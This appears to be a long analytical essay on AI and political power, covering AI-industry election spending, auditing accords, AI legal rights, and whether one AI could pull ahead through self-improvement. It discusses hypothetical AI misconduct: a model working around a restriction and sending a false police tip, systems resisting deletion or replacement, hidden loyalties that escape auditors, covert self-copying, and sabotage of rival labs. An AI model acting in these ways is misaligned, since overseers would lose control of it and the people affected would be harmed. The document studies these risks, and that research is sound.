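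AI companies and their investors already compete for political power. In the United States, much of their political money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. By the end of September 2026, AI groups had put tens of millions of dollars into that year's races, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026).

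The industry was divided. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) also found super PACs on both sides of the fight over regulation.

The campaign against regulation went badly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, as did their biggest general-election bet. Public First, which had an interest in saying so, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The defeats suggest that voters can still resist AI money when they know where it comes from. The results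 are weaker evidence about lobbying, which voters rarely see and which can influence whoever wins. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

The companies also bargain directly with the government. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

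Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

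The White House made this deal with six companies and no AI systems, which fits the view that owners are the political actors. But an auditor who checks only whether a company controls its model could approve a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive. Auditors would have to look for hidden loyalties to catch this, and they might hesitate to accuse the company that pays them.

Stricter government control has its own danger, because governments use AI too. Hadshar notes that more oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, fear that restrictions on AI would become a permanent expansion of state power. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example. They would rather help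 hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves, since rivals can match the leading models within months despite any restrictions. That would reduce the damage from attacks, but it wouldn't stop a president from seizing power with an army that no longer needed soldiers.

### When a system would count as an actor itself

This view would fail if AI systems began to pursue political aims of their own. Disobedience alone would not prove that they had, because a broken lift also ignores instructions. Better evidence would be a system that:

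- pursues the same aim across different tasks and users;
- continues after its owner tells it to stop;
- gathers money, allies or authority for later use;
- tries to influence who can correct or replace it.

Suppose a company tests a model with access to the live internet. The model runs into a restriction, works around it, and sends a false tip about a murder to a police website. The company finds out two months later and cuts off the model's internet access.

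In an incident like this, the model would be far from pursuing political aims. The false tip would bring it no money, allies or authority. A system that gets around an obstacle may only be trying too hard to finish its task, and that motive disappears when the task ends. If the company could cut off the model's internet access, it would still have control over the model acting on its behalf.

The habit would still be worrying. Owners use restrictions to control delegates, and a system that treats restrictions as obstacles would be much more dangerous if it had a broader aim. The two-month delay also matters, because an owner with the power to stop a system may not know that the system needs to be stopped.

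### Influence without disobedience

An AI delegate can also shape what its owner decides while following every instruction. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have produced the formula behind President Trump's tariffs. AI Futures Project notes that four of the most popular models recommended the same approach to people who asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI for this. If the reports are true, an official asked an AI system a question and used the answer, and a different answer might have changed the terms of trade for much of the world.

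Owners can usually guard against a bad adviser by consulting another. In this case, four models from competing developers agreed, so a careful official who checked all four would only have become more confident.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But an adviser can usually influence a decision without doing that. A minister who asks an AI system for three ways to cut hospital waiting times will probably choose one of them, so the system influences the decision by what it leaves off the list.

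Narayanan sees the danger in his own work. He thinks that people who use AI agents as black boxes, giving them a task and accepting the result, will gradually give up control. He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which people hand over tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. His solution is to learn a task himself before using AI for it, and he spends about ten hours a week learning and trying out new ways to work. Giving each of a ministry's ten thousand officials that much time would be expensive.

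It can also be unclear who is responsible for this kind of influence. Hadshar says AI advisers might favour the companies that built them because the companies trained them to, or because nobody thought about how the training could skew their advice. The company is the political actor in the first case, but in the second, the advice still changes what governments do even though no owner chose to bias it.

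Owners remain in charge as long as they can reject a system's advice, explain why, and get the work done another way. Officials who can't do this still have the legal authority to decide, but in practice they are passing on the system's decisions.

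## The view that law and institutions decide the outcome

On this view, the rules that AI systems compete under matter more than the number of systems or owners. Twenty competing systems could serve people well in a country where courts make them pay for the harm they do, because a system would then get ahead by doing useful work. The same twenty could serve people badly in a country where a system can keep whatever it seizes, since competition there rewards theft.

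### What Madison assumed about rivals

The classic version of the idea comes from *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of the essays that urged Americans to ratify their constitution. James Madison didn't trust written limits alone to stop one branch of government from absorbing the others. He wanted the people who ran each branch to have legal means of resisting the others and personal motives for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president, for example, can veto a bill, and has a personal motive to resist Congress because letting it take over would mean losing an office that took years to win.

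Madison also argued that in a large republic with many regions, trades and churches, a majority that wants to oppress a minority has to form from groups that disagree about most things. He still regarded the voters as the main control on government and the rivalry between branches as an extra precaution.

His argument needs rivals of a particular kind:

- Their interests are separate, so a gain for one office-holder is a loss for another.
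- Each can block the others and survive the attempt.
- Nobody can occupy several offices at once.
- People outside the government can dismiss those inside it.

The first condition already fails at times among humans, since members of Congress often defend a president of their own party against Congress itself. With AI systems it could fail completely. If a ministry, the tax office and their auditors all run on copies of one model, all three may have the same aims. Madison's argument therefore supports having many AI systems only if something keeps them separate and ensures that people can dismiss them.

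### Rights to trade and own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, all of which corporations already have. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They consider systems that have roughly human ability, can plan, and have goals that partly conflict with people's.

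Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and a system that foresees this has reason to resist. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Each cell lists the AI side's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
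| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. The AI side gets more by attacking whether people attack (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), and the same is true for people. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI side already expects people to delete it.

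A right not to be deleted is of limited help. Suppose that when people exploit the AI side, this right makes obedience worth 1,500 to it and leaves people with 3,500. The AI side will then obey, but if people left it alone, it would do best by attacking. The arrangement is also fragile. It would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI side, but less than 999 to go on preferring exploitation to leaving it alone.

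Trade works differently because it creates something new to share. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, each side is tempted to take what it wants and deliver nothing. If courts award damages for failing to deliver, both sides do better by delivering. In the model, a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. Each completed trade gives both sides only 3, but they can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001.

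| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer the best choice whatever the other side does. If people keep trading, the AI side should too.

### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 can mislead because the incentive to keep trading depends on future trades. A real system that had already completed 1,667 trades would keep its earnings and could still attack. If it expected only 1,000 more profitable trades, worth 3,000 in total, an attack worth 5,000 would look better. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive disappears once people have nothing left that AI systems want to buy.

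Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But with enough impatience, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. For the total to exceed 5,000, the loss per trade has to stay below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year at one trade a day, but only about 3% at one trade a week. The argument is therefore stronger for frequent everyday commerce than for occasional large deals.

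Each side must also believe that the other will keep trading, because mutual attack is still stable, in that a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The payoffs in the second table determine how confident the AI side must be that the other side will trade before trading is its better choice.

| Trades it expects | Value of lasting trade | How sure it must be that people won't attack |
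|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

Law could help here even if it changed none of the payoffs. If a parliament grants AI systems rights and courts uphold them year after year, the systems have evidence of what people intend to do.

Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could not copy themselves or soon become far more capable than their trading partners, as AI systems might.

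Under this design, AI systems would hold economic power, and ordinary courts would enforce their rights. All three rights would be necessary. Portugal's Inquisition shows what happens when traders can make contracts but can't protect themselves or their property. It seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. As a result, the merchants' creditors could not recover their loans, and foreigners grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

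People would keep the power to write the laws. Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves without oversight, improve their own abilities or keep their workings private, since secrecy would make it harder to judge who would win a war. They make no firm recommendation about giving AI systems the vote, and point out that immigrants and foreign companies often have secure property without it. Courts could also stop recognising a system's contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. But owners would lose the veto they have now, so a company could no longer delete a system simply because it preferred a newer one.

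### Dividing power among four kinds of actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who already count some AI systems as actors, borrow directly from Madison. They divide society into people, the state, enterprises and AI, and want to prevent any one of the four from dominating. Their title calls AI the "Digital Gorilla" because everyone else has to adjust to what it does. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, physical, authority that people accept as legitimate, control over what counts as fact, and influence over how people interpret the facts. AI could be an actor in this system without becoming a legal person.

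Their proposals give different people the power to stop an AI system at different points.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Local impact assessment | Communities | The use of a system in their area |
| Human override | Whoever is in charge of a high-stakes decision | That decision |
| Sunset clause | Lawmakers | A system's authority, which lapses unless they renew it |
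| Oversight body with subpoena power | Independent inspectors | Unlawful or harmful conduct that they uncover |
| Barred decisions | Courts | AI rulings on matters such as criminal sentences and asylum |

They would also make organisations that use AI legally responsible for acting in the interests of the people it affects, and have the state build its own AI so that it doesn't depend on companies.

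The sunset clause is probably the most useful of these rules, because it protects people even if lawmakers do nothing. But it works only if the state can still manage without the system.

Two British cases show the difference. In 2020, the government used an algorithm to award school-leaving grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. The algorithm marked down students at disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to assessments by teachers, who were still there and knew their students. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. The department paused parts of the system in response to criticism, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that its logic remains embedded in welfare administration.

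The design is less Madisonian than it sounds. The ways it lists for AI to check people are harms, such as manipulating their choices and eroding their attention. A president's veto protects an office that the president wants to keep, but the design gives AI systems no office to defend and no reason to defend one. AI's main role is to be restrained by the other three. Rivalry between AI systems plays only a small part, through competition between public, private and open-source developers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that their design could decay into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions.

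### Markets with a boundary

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines the markets where AI agents would trade and compete. It classifies these markets by whether they were designed or emerged without a plan, and by how easily money and financial problems pass between them and the human economy. The researchers expect that, on the present course, a vast agent economy will emerge unplanned, with few barriers to the human one. They would rather build markets with a deliberate boundary, so that a crash inside one would not drain people's savings.

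They also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget to bid for scarce goods, an idea adapted from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If two patients' agents bid for the earlier of two appointments, the richer patient could not pay more to get it. A patient with a more capable agent might still do better, so equal budgets would be fairest if the agents were about equally capable.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues think general human-level ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents that hire one another, instead of in a single model. One agent might find data, another analyse it and a third carry out the plan. A laboratory that tested each model separately could miss what they can do together. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore govern the market as well as the models, with verified identities, records of past conduct, and circuit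 breakers like those on stock exchanges, which halt trading when something goes wrong.

In such a market, the operator would hold most of the power. It could enforce its rules by excluding agents that broke them. People could check what entered and left the market, and could stop it entirely. However, an operator that nobody could challenge would come close to being a single dominant agent, no matter how many rivals traded inside, so it would need competitors or an outside regulator.

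It may also be hard to keep agents inside a bounded market. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. A company that runs all the agents in a system can govern all of it. On a platform shared by several organisations, members agree on rules but no member controls everything. The open internet has no central authority, and many of the necessary controls are beyond any one organisation's reach. OpenAI's Dots already shop on the open internet. If goods are cheaper outside a bounded market, people will send their agents outside unless a law or a real advantage keeps them in.

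### Systems trained as if they were alone

Rules for agents have to account for how agents will react to them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that current training prepares AI systems badly for a world in which others react to what they do. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, reward it using a frozen model of human preferences, and test it on fixed questions, none of which change in response to what the model does.

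Once developers release an AI agent, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to its overall behavior. The usual mathematical model of an agent leaves this out, because it assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A system that exploits a pattern in old data gives others a reason to break the pattern, and the harder it exploits the pattern, the sooner they will.

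The paper opens with a story set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users are sure of a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although each system has done exactly what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

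Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on one of the better arrangements open to it, so a system can be uncooperative in their sense without being hostile. Their strongest evidence comes from simple pricing algorithms, which have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. This is a good reason to doubt that more capable systems will automatically produce better markets. It also complicates the remedy, because these algorithms learned alongside each other and ended up cooperating at customers' expense.

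A simple rule could solve the restaurants' problem by requiring a $20 deposit for each booking, refunded when the diners arrive. A system that made fifty false bookings would lose $1,000, which could deter it even if it had no concern for restaurants. But it might start selling its spare bookings, and someone would then have to change the rule. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update a model within days, while legislation can take years. Circuit breakers are useful partly because they can take effect without a vote.

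### When one system can fill every office

Copying is the hardest problem for all three designs. A human official who wants more power has to win over other people, which takes time and creates witnesses, while an AI system might need only more computers to run copies of itself. To keep power divided, inspectors would have to detect every secret expansion, including copies in other countries and improvements that needed no new hardware.

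Copying does have limits. Someone has to pay for the servers, and three copies that sell the same service will drive down its price. Copies that have different experiences may develop different goals and become rivals. Other AI systems would also have reason to report an expansion that threatened them. These limits work best on copies that have to earn money to keep running, and would do little to stop a system that could steal computing power and keep its copies working towards the same goal.

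Governments could at least avoid creating the problem themselves by refusing to use the same family of models in an agency and in the body that audits it. They could also treat all copies of a model as one party when they set limits on property or market share. Both rules would require reliable ways to identify a model, which is one reason the DeepMind proposals emphasize identity so heavily.

### Lawful wealth and the power to enforce

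Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system will keep the peace as long as it expects to gain more from trade than from victory, even though property rights could make it rich enough to win a war. They conclude that, where AI rights make any difference, they are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

This argument addresses the fear of a violent takeover better than the fear of a peaceful one. The patient AI investor in the earlier example came to own most of the world's wealth without breaking a contract. Governments could tax such fortunes, but Salib and Goldstein observe that governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily that trade stops being worthwhile. Governments would have the same reason not to tax rich AI systems that heavily. Even without a vote, AI systems could also spend money on lobbying, unless the law prevented it.

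Shared property law might still protect people who had become relatively poor. *The case for AI property rights*, by the blogger guive, takes Hanson's point about the fear of being robbed next and applies it to AI systems covered by the same property law as people. Shared legal rights slightly weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's reply about the farmer and his hens, because the farmer and his hens don't hold property under the same law. If AI systems and people did, the systems would find it harder to void people's titles without casting doubt on their own. But the systems could still agree to rob only people if a clear line between humans and AI systems remained.

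All these rules depend on someone who can enforce them. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the winning side would leave no court where the other could sue. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to handle, but a court's judgment has force only because officials carry it out. If AI systems did the work of police and court staff, enforcement would depend on the same systems the judgment was meant to bind.

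Some scholars of international relations think that law among states has little effect of its own, since no world government enforces it. Salib and Goldstein answer that AI companies, judges and police work inside countries where law does shape what people do. A judge will not enforce an AI system's contract just because game theory supports doing so. Legislators have to change the law first, which is slow. Their answer is persuasive as long as people staff the institutions or can replace the AI systems that do. Once neither is true, the law would hold only as far as AI systems had an interest in upholding it.

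### The law on AI personhood

For now, the law lets owners copy, alter or delete an AI system as they like, and courts will back them. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property, managing companies or marrying. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused, but the European Union later dropped the idea.

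A ban like Ohio's would rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal. It would not affect the other two designs, because a city can veto an AI system, and a market can expel one, without treating it as a person.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He thought many of the right ethical principles were already known, and that the world needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

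A company could abuse AI personhood by moving a risky business into an AI "person" with no money and telling victims to sue it instead. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring insurance and keeping the company liable as well. The Pope's objection is strongest for delegates such as the Dots, which have owners who can be held responsible for them. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with systems that their owners can no longer reliably control, and holding an owner responsible for such a system would not stop it.

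## Whether one system would pull ahead of the rest

Courts, rivals and shareholders can restrain an AI system only while it is too weak to ignore them. If one system got far enough ahead, all of them could lose that ability. How far ahead it would need to be depends on how long its lead lasts and how much it can do in that time.

### What a head start is worth

Beren Millidge, who expects AI systems of roughly equal power to develop cooperative values, considered in January 2026 how one of them might become more powerful than the rest. It would need a lead over its rivals and a way to improve fast enough to use that lead. This kind of improvement is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version.

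The length of a lead matters less than its ratio to the time ability takes to double. If two developers improve at the same rate, with ability doubling every d months, then a developer that is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as able as its rival.

| Ability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

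The advantage stays the same as long as both developers keep that pace, and it grows if the leader is also faster. A leader that doubled every 3.6 months while its rival doubled every 7.2 months would multiply its advantage by about 3.2 each year.

The formula also assumes that a system four times as able improves itself four times as fast. If it improves only twice as fast, the lead fades. A system with a three-month head start is then 1.56 times as able as its rival once the rival has been improving for a year, but only 1.10 times as able after five years. Millidge thinks the circumstantial evidence points towards diminishing returns like these. Developers have had to keep multiplying their training resources to get the same steady gains. Computer chips are a counterexample, because they improved exponentially for decades and, as far as he knows, investment did not rise exponentially throughout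 that time.

Older arguments for a sudden takeover relied on the assumption that ability could double within hours or even seconds, since a machine would think at the speed of its processor. Today's models produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A developer with a three-month lead could at best finish one new model before its rival reached the point where it had started. AI systems could improve the software around a model much faster, because that doesn't require retraining. They might also find ways to learn that are unlike anything AI companies use now, which is why Millidge holds his doubts about very fast self-improvement only weakly.

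### Turning ability into power

A much more able system would still have to use its ability to gain power before its rivals caught up, and most routes to power are slow. Elections come every few years. A company could try to buy up the world's computing power or hire away its competitors' staff, but earning the money to do so would probably take longer than a few months.

Sabotage is quicker. A system that broke into a rival's computers could delete its models, or plant small errors that made every later model slightly worse. Planting errors might be more effective, because the rival could spend months looking for a problem in its research. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, especially if they have their own AI engineers, but he suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. Attacking a rival's staff with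 a biological weapon might take weeks to months, and the attacker would have to prepare in secret while the defenders could work openly.

If he is right about these speeds, computer security at the second- and third-placed developers strongly affects whether the leading developer can become dominant. Those two developers have a strong commercial reason to invest in security anyway.

The same reasoning is also an argument for racing. Someone who fears a single ruler might want the second developer to work as fast as it can, even with no hope of winning, because a smaller gap gives the winner less time to seize control. But a developer in a hurry also has less time for safety. Racing makes sense only if a bad ruler is a greater danger than several hastily built systems, and people in this debate disagree about whether it is.

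### When rivals combine against a leader

A system might not need a sudden breakthrough to pull ahead of the rest. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, larger empires have more land, which supports more cities, which produce more science and soldiers, until nobody can stop them. The designers add penalties for size to keep the game interesting. Millidge points out that real empires mostly didn't face those penalties, and that a leading AI system could also use its lead to keep growing.

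When people play these games against each other, the weaker players expect the leader to win and join forces to prevent it, and long games tend to settle into two nearly equal alliances. A leading AI system could face the same problem, since it might beat any one rival but lose to several at once.

Suppose, as a simplification, that allies can add their abilities together. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a system with a three-month lead has 1.8 times the ability of each rival, so any two rivals three months behind it have more ability combined than it does. If each rival is instead three months behind the one in front, it takes the next three together to exceed the leader, with 0.56 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 1.06 times its ability.

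If each developer trails the one ahead by more than the time it takes ability to double, each has less than half the ability of the one ahead, and all the followers combined have less than the leader, however many there are. At the current pace, this would take gaps of more than 3.6 months. If ability doubled every week, gaps of eight days would be enough.

Coalitions are also less dependable outside games. Players can message each other instantly and care only about winning, while historical states communicated slowly and had other concerns. AI systems could communicate easily, but the leader could offer one rival a generous share to stay out of the fight, and rivals can't combine against a lead they don't know about.

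The leader would also find it easier to coordinate its copies than a coalition would to coordinate its members. Large human organisations lose much of the benefit of their size to the shirking and monitoring that Dai described, and people communicate slowly, at around a word a second. Copies of one AI system might share the same goals and exchange their internal data directly, at speeds closer to a trillion bytes a second. Millidge therefore expects AI systems to keep gaining from growth well past the size at which a company or an empire would start to break up. A coalition of separately built systems with separate aims would still have the problems of shirking and monitoring.

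He nevertheless concludes that a single ruler is unlikely in the medium term unless self-improvement is very fast and whoever gets ahead through it acts quickly. He expects a few strong systems that hold each other in check, though he calls confidence in such predictions foolhardy.

### How fast ability is growing

The figure of 3.6 months is the new doubling time for AI models' time horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the figure in November.

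ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. If that error affected every model equally, it would cancel out when comparing two developers.

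Doubling the horizon does not mean doubling ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer.

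None of these scales measures political power either. If one system can finish an 18-hour programming task and its rival only a 10-hour one, the first has a 1.8-fold lead in task length, but it might still have fewer voters, soldiers and dollars than its rival.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark projections with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while the companies' own data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the tasks in those records may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which had released less data, may have been ahead of both companies. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to treat the benchmark figure as a measure of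 what a company's AI can do unaided.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

By late 2026 there was some evidence that a developer's progress had sped up because AI was doing the research. This is better evidence of self-improvement than the benchmark trend, which can't show on its own whether self-improvement has begun.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence it saw allowed several interpretations.

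Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, reasons that a doubling would imply a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards like this:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
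2. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace may therefore take a speed-up of about 10 times by now.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times, which fits, though people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly, but the third step also counts against her view, because the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady.

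*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its pseudonymous author still adds to, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Each company sped up once, at a different time, and took the lead when it did, so on this reading the data show the lead changing hands.

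Evidence from Google is mixed on whether AI is speeding up AI development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and faster release of the latest Gemini models. He also said that people would keep oversight of the process. The report's finding and his claim could both be true if AI help has been making up for research that is getting harder.

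### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

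That may have been OpenAI recovering from a setback rather than the start of a runaway lead. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power almost at once, but gains of that kind run out. The scores listed in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, support this reading, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

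Loss also leaves out much of what makes a system useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The index showed no sudden change when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a model can improve on tests while its loss barely changes, or the reverse.

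Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Choices about what to research are harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI can write all the code but can't choose good experiments, human judgement will limit how quickly any developer pulls ahead.

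### How close the developers are

The leading public models were close together in autumn 2026. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on its intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model had scored 30, and a smaller Google model 41. Google had fallen well behind but caught up with one release, which would be hard to explain if small leads already compounded.

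Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how far a new ability spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the leading models within months. That is reassuring at the current pace, because with ability doubling every 3.6 months, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of about 3.2. If ability came to double every month, the same rival would trail by a factor of 64, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

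Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stresses that developers have stronger unreleased models and run them with roughly 10,000 times the computing power available to an ordinary user. In Anthropic's case, the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Computing power matters more as AI takes over the research. If labour and computing power count equally, as Cotra assumes, a developer with twice its rival's computing power and the same number of researchers does research √2, or about 1.4, times as fast while people do the work. Once AI systems do the work, twice the computing power can also run twice as many of them, and the research goes √(2 × 2) = 2 times as fast. A company that has a modest advantage today because it has more chips could therefore have a much larger one later.

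### What would show a lead growing

The five views depend on different answers to whether one system would pull ahead. Competition can protect people only if the leader's advantage stays small enough for the others to outweigh it, and people may need something closer to a tie to keep their own influence. In the earlier example of two AI systems and humanity, people's 4 units of power gave them no influence once one system held 52 of the 100. The fear that competition itself pushes people aside also assumes a close race, because a dominant system could end the competition.

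Yudkowsky's argument needs fewer assumptions if one system pulls ahead, because a misaligned leader could ignore people without making a deal with anyone. For those who think owners hold the power, the gap between companies or governments matters most, and a company's unreleased model matters more than anything it sells. Laws take time, and if a legislature takes two years to respond, the leader may have gone through six or seven doublings by then.

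Several things that outsiders could measure would help to settle the question.

| Measurement | A lead is growing if | A lead is shrinking if |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a new ability | It rises relative to the doubling time | It falls relative to the doubling time |
| Progress at each developer | One speeds up and the others don't follow | The others speed up in turn |
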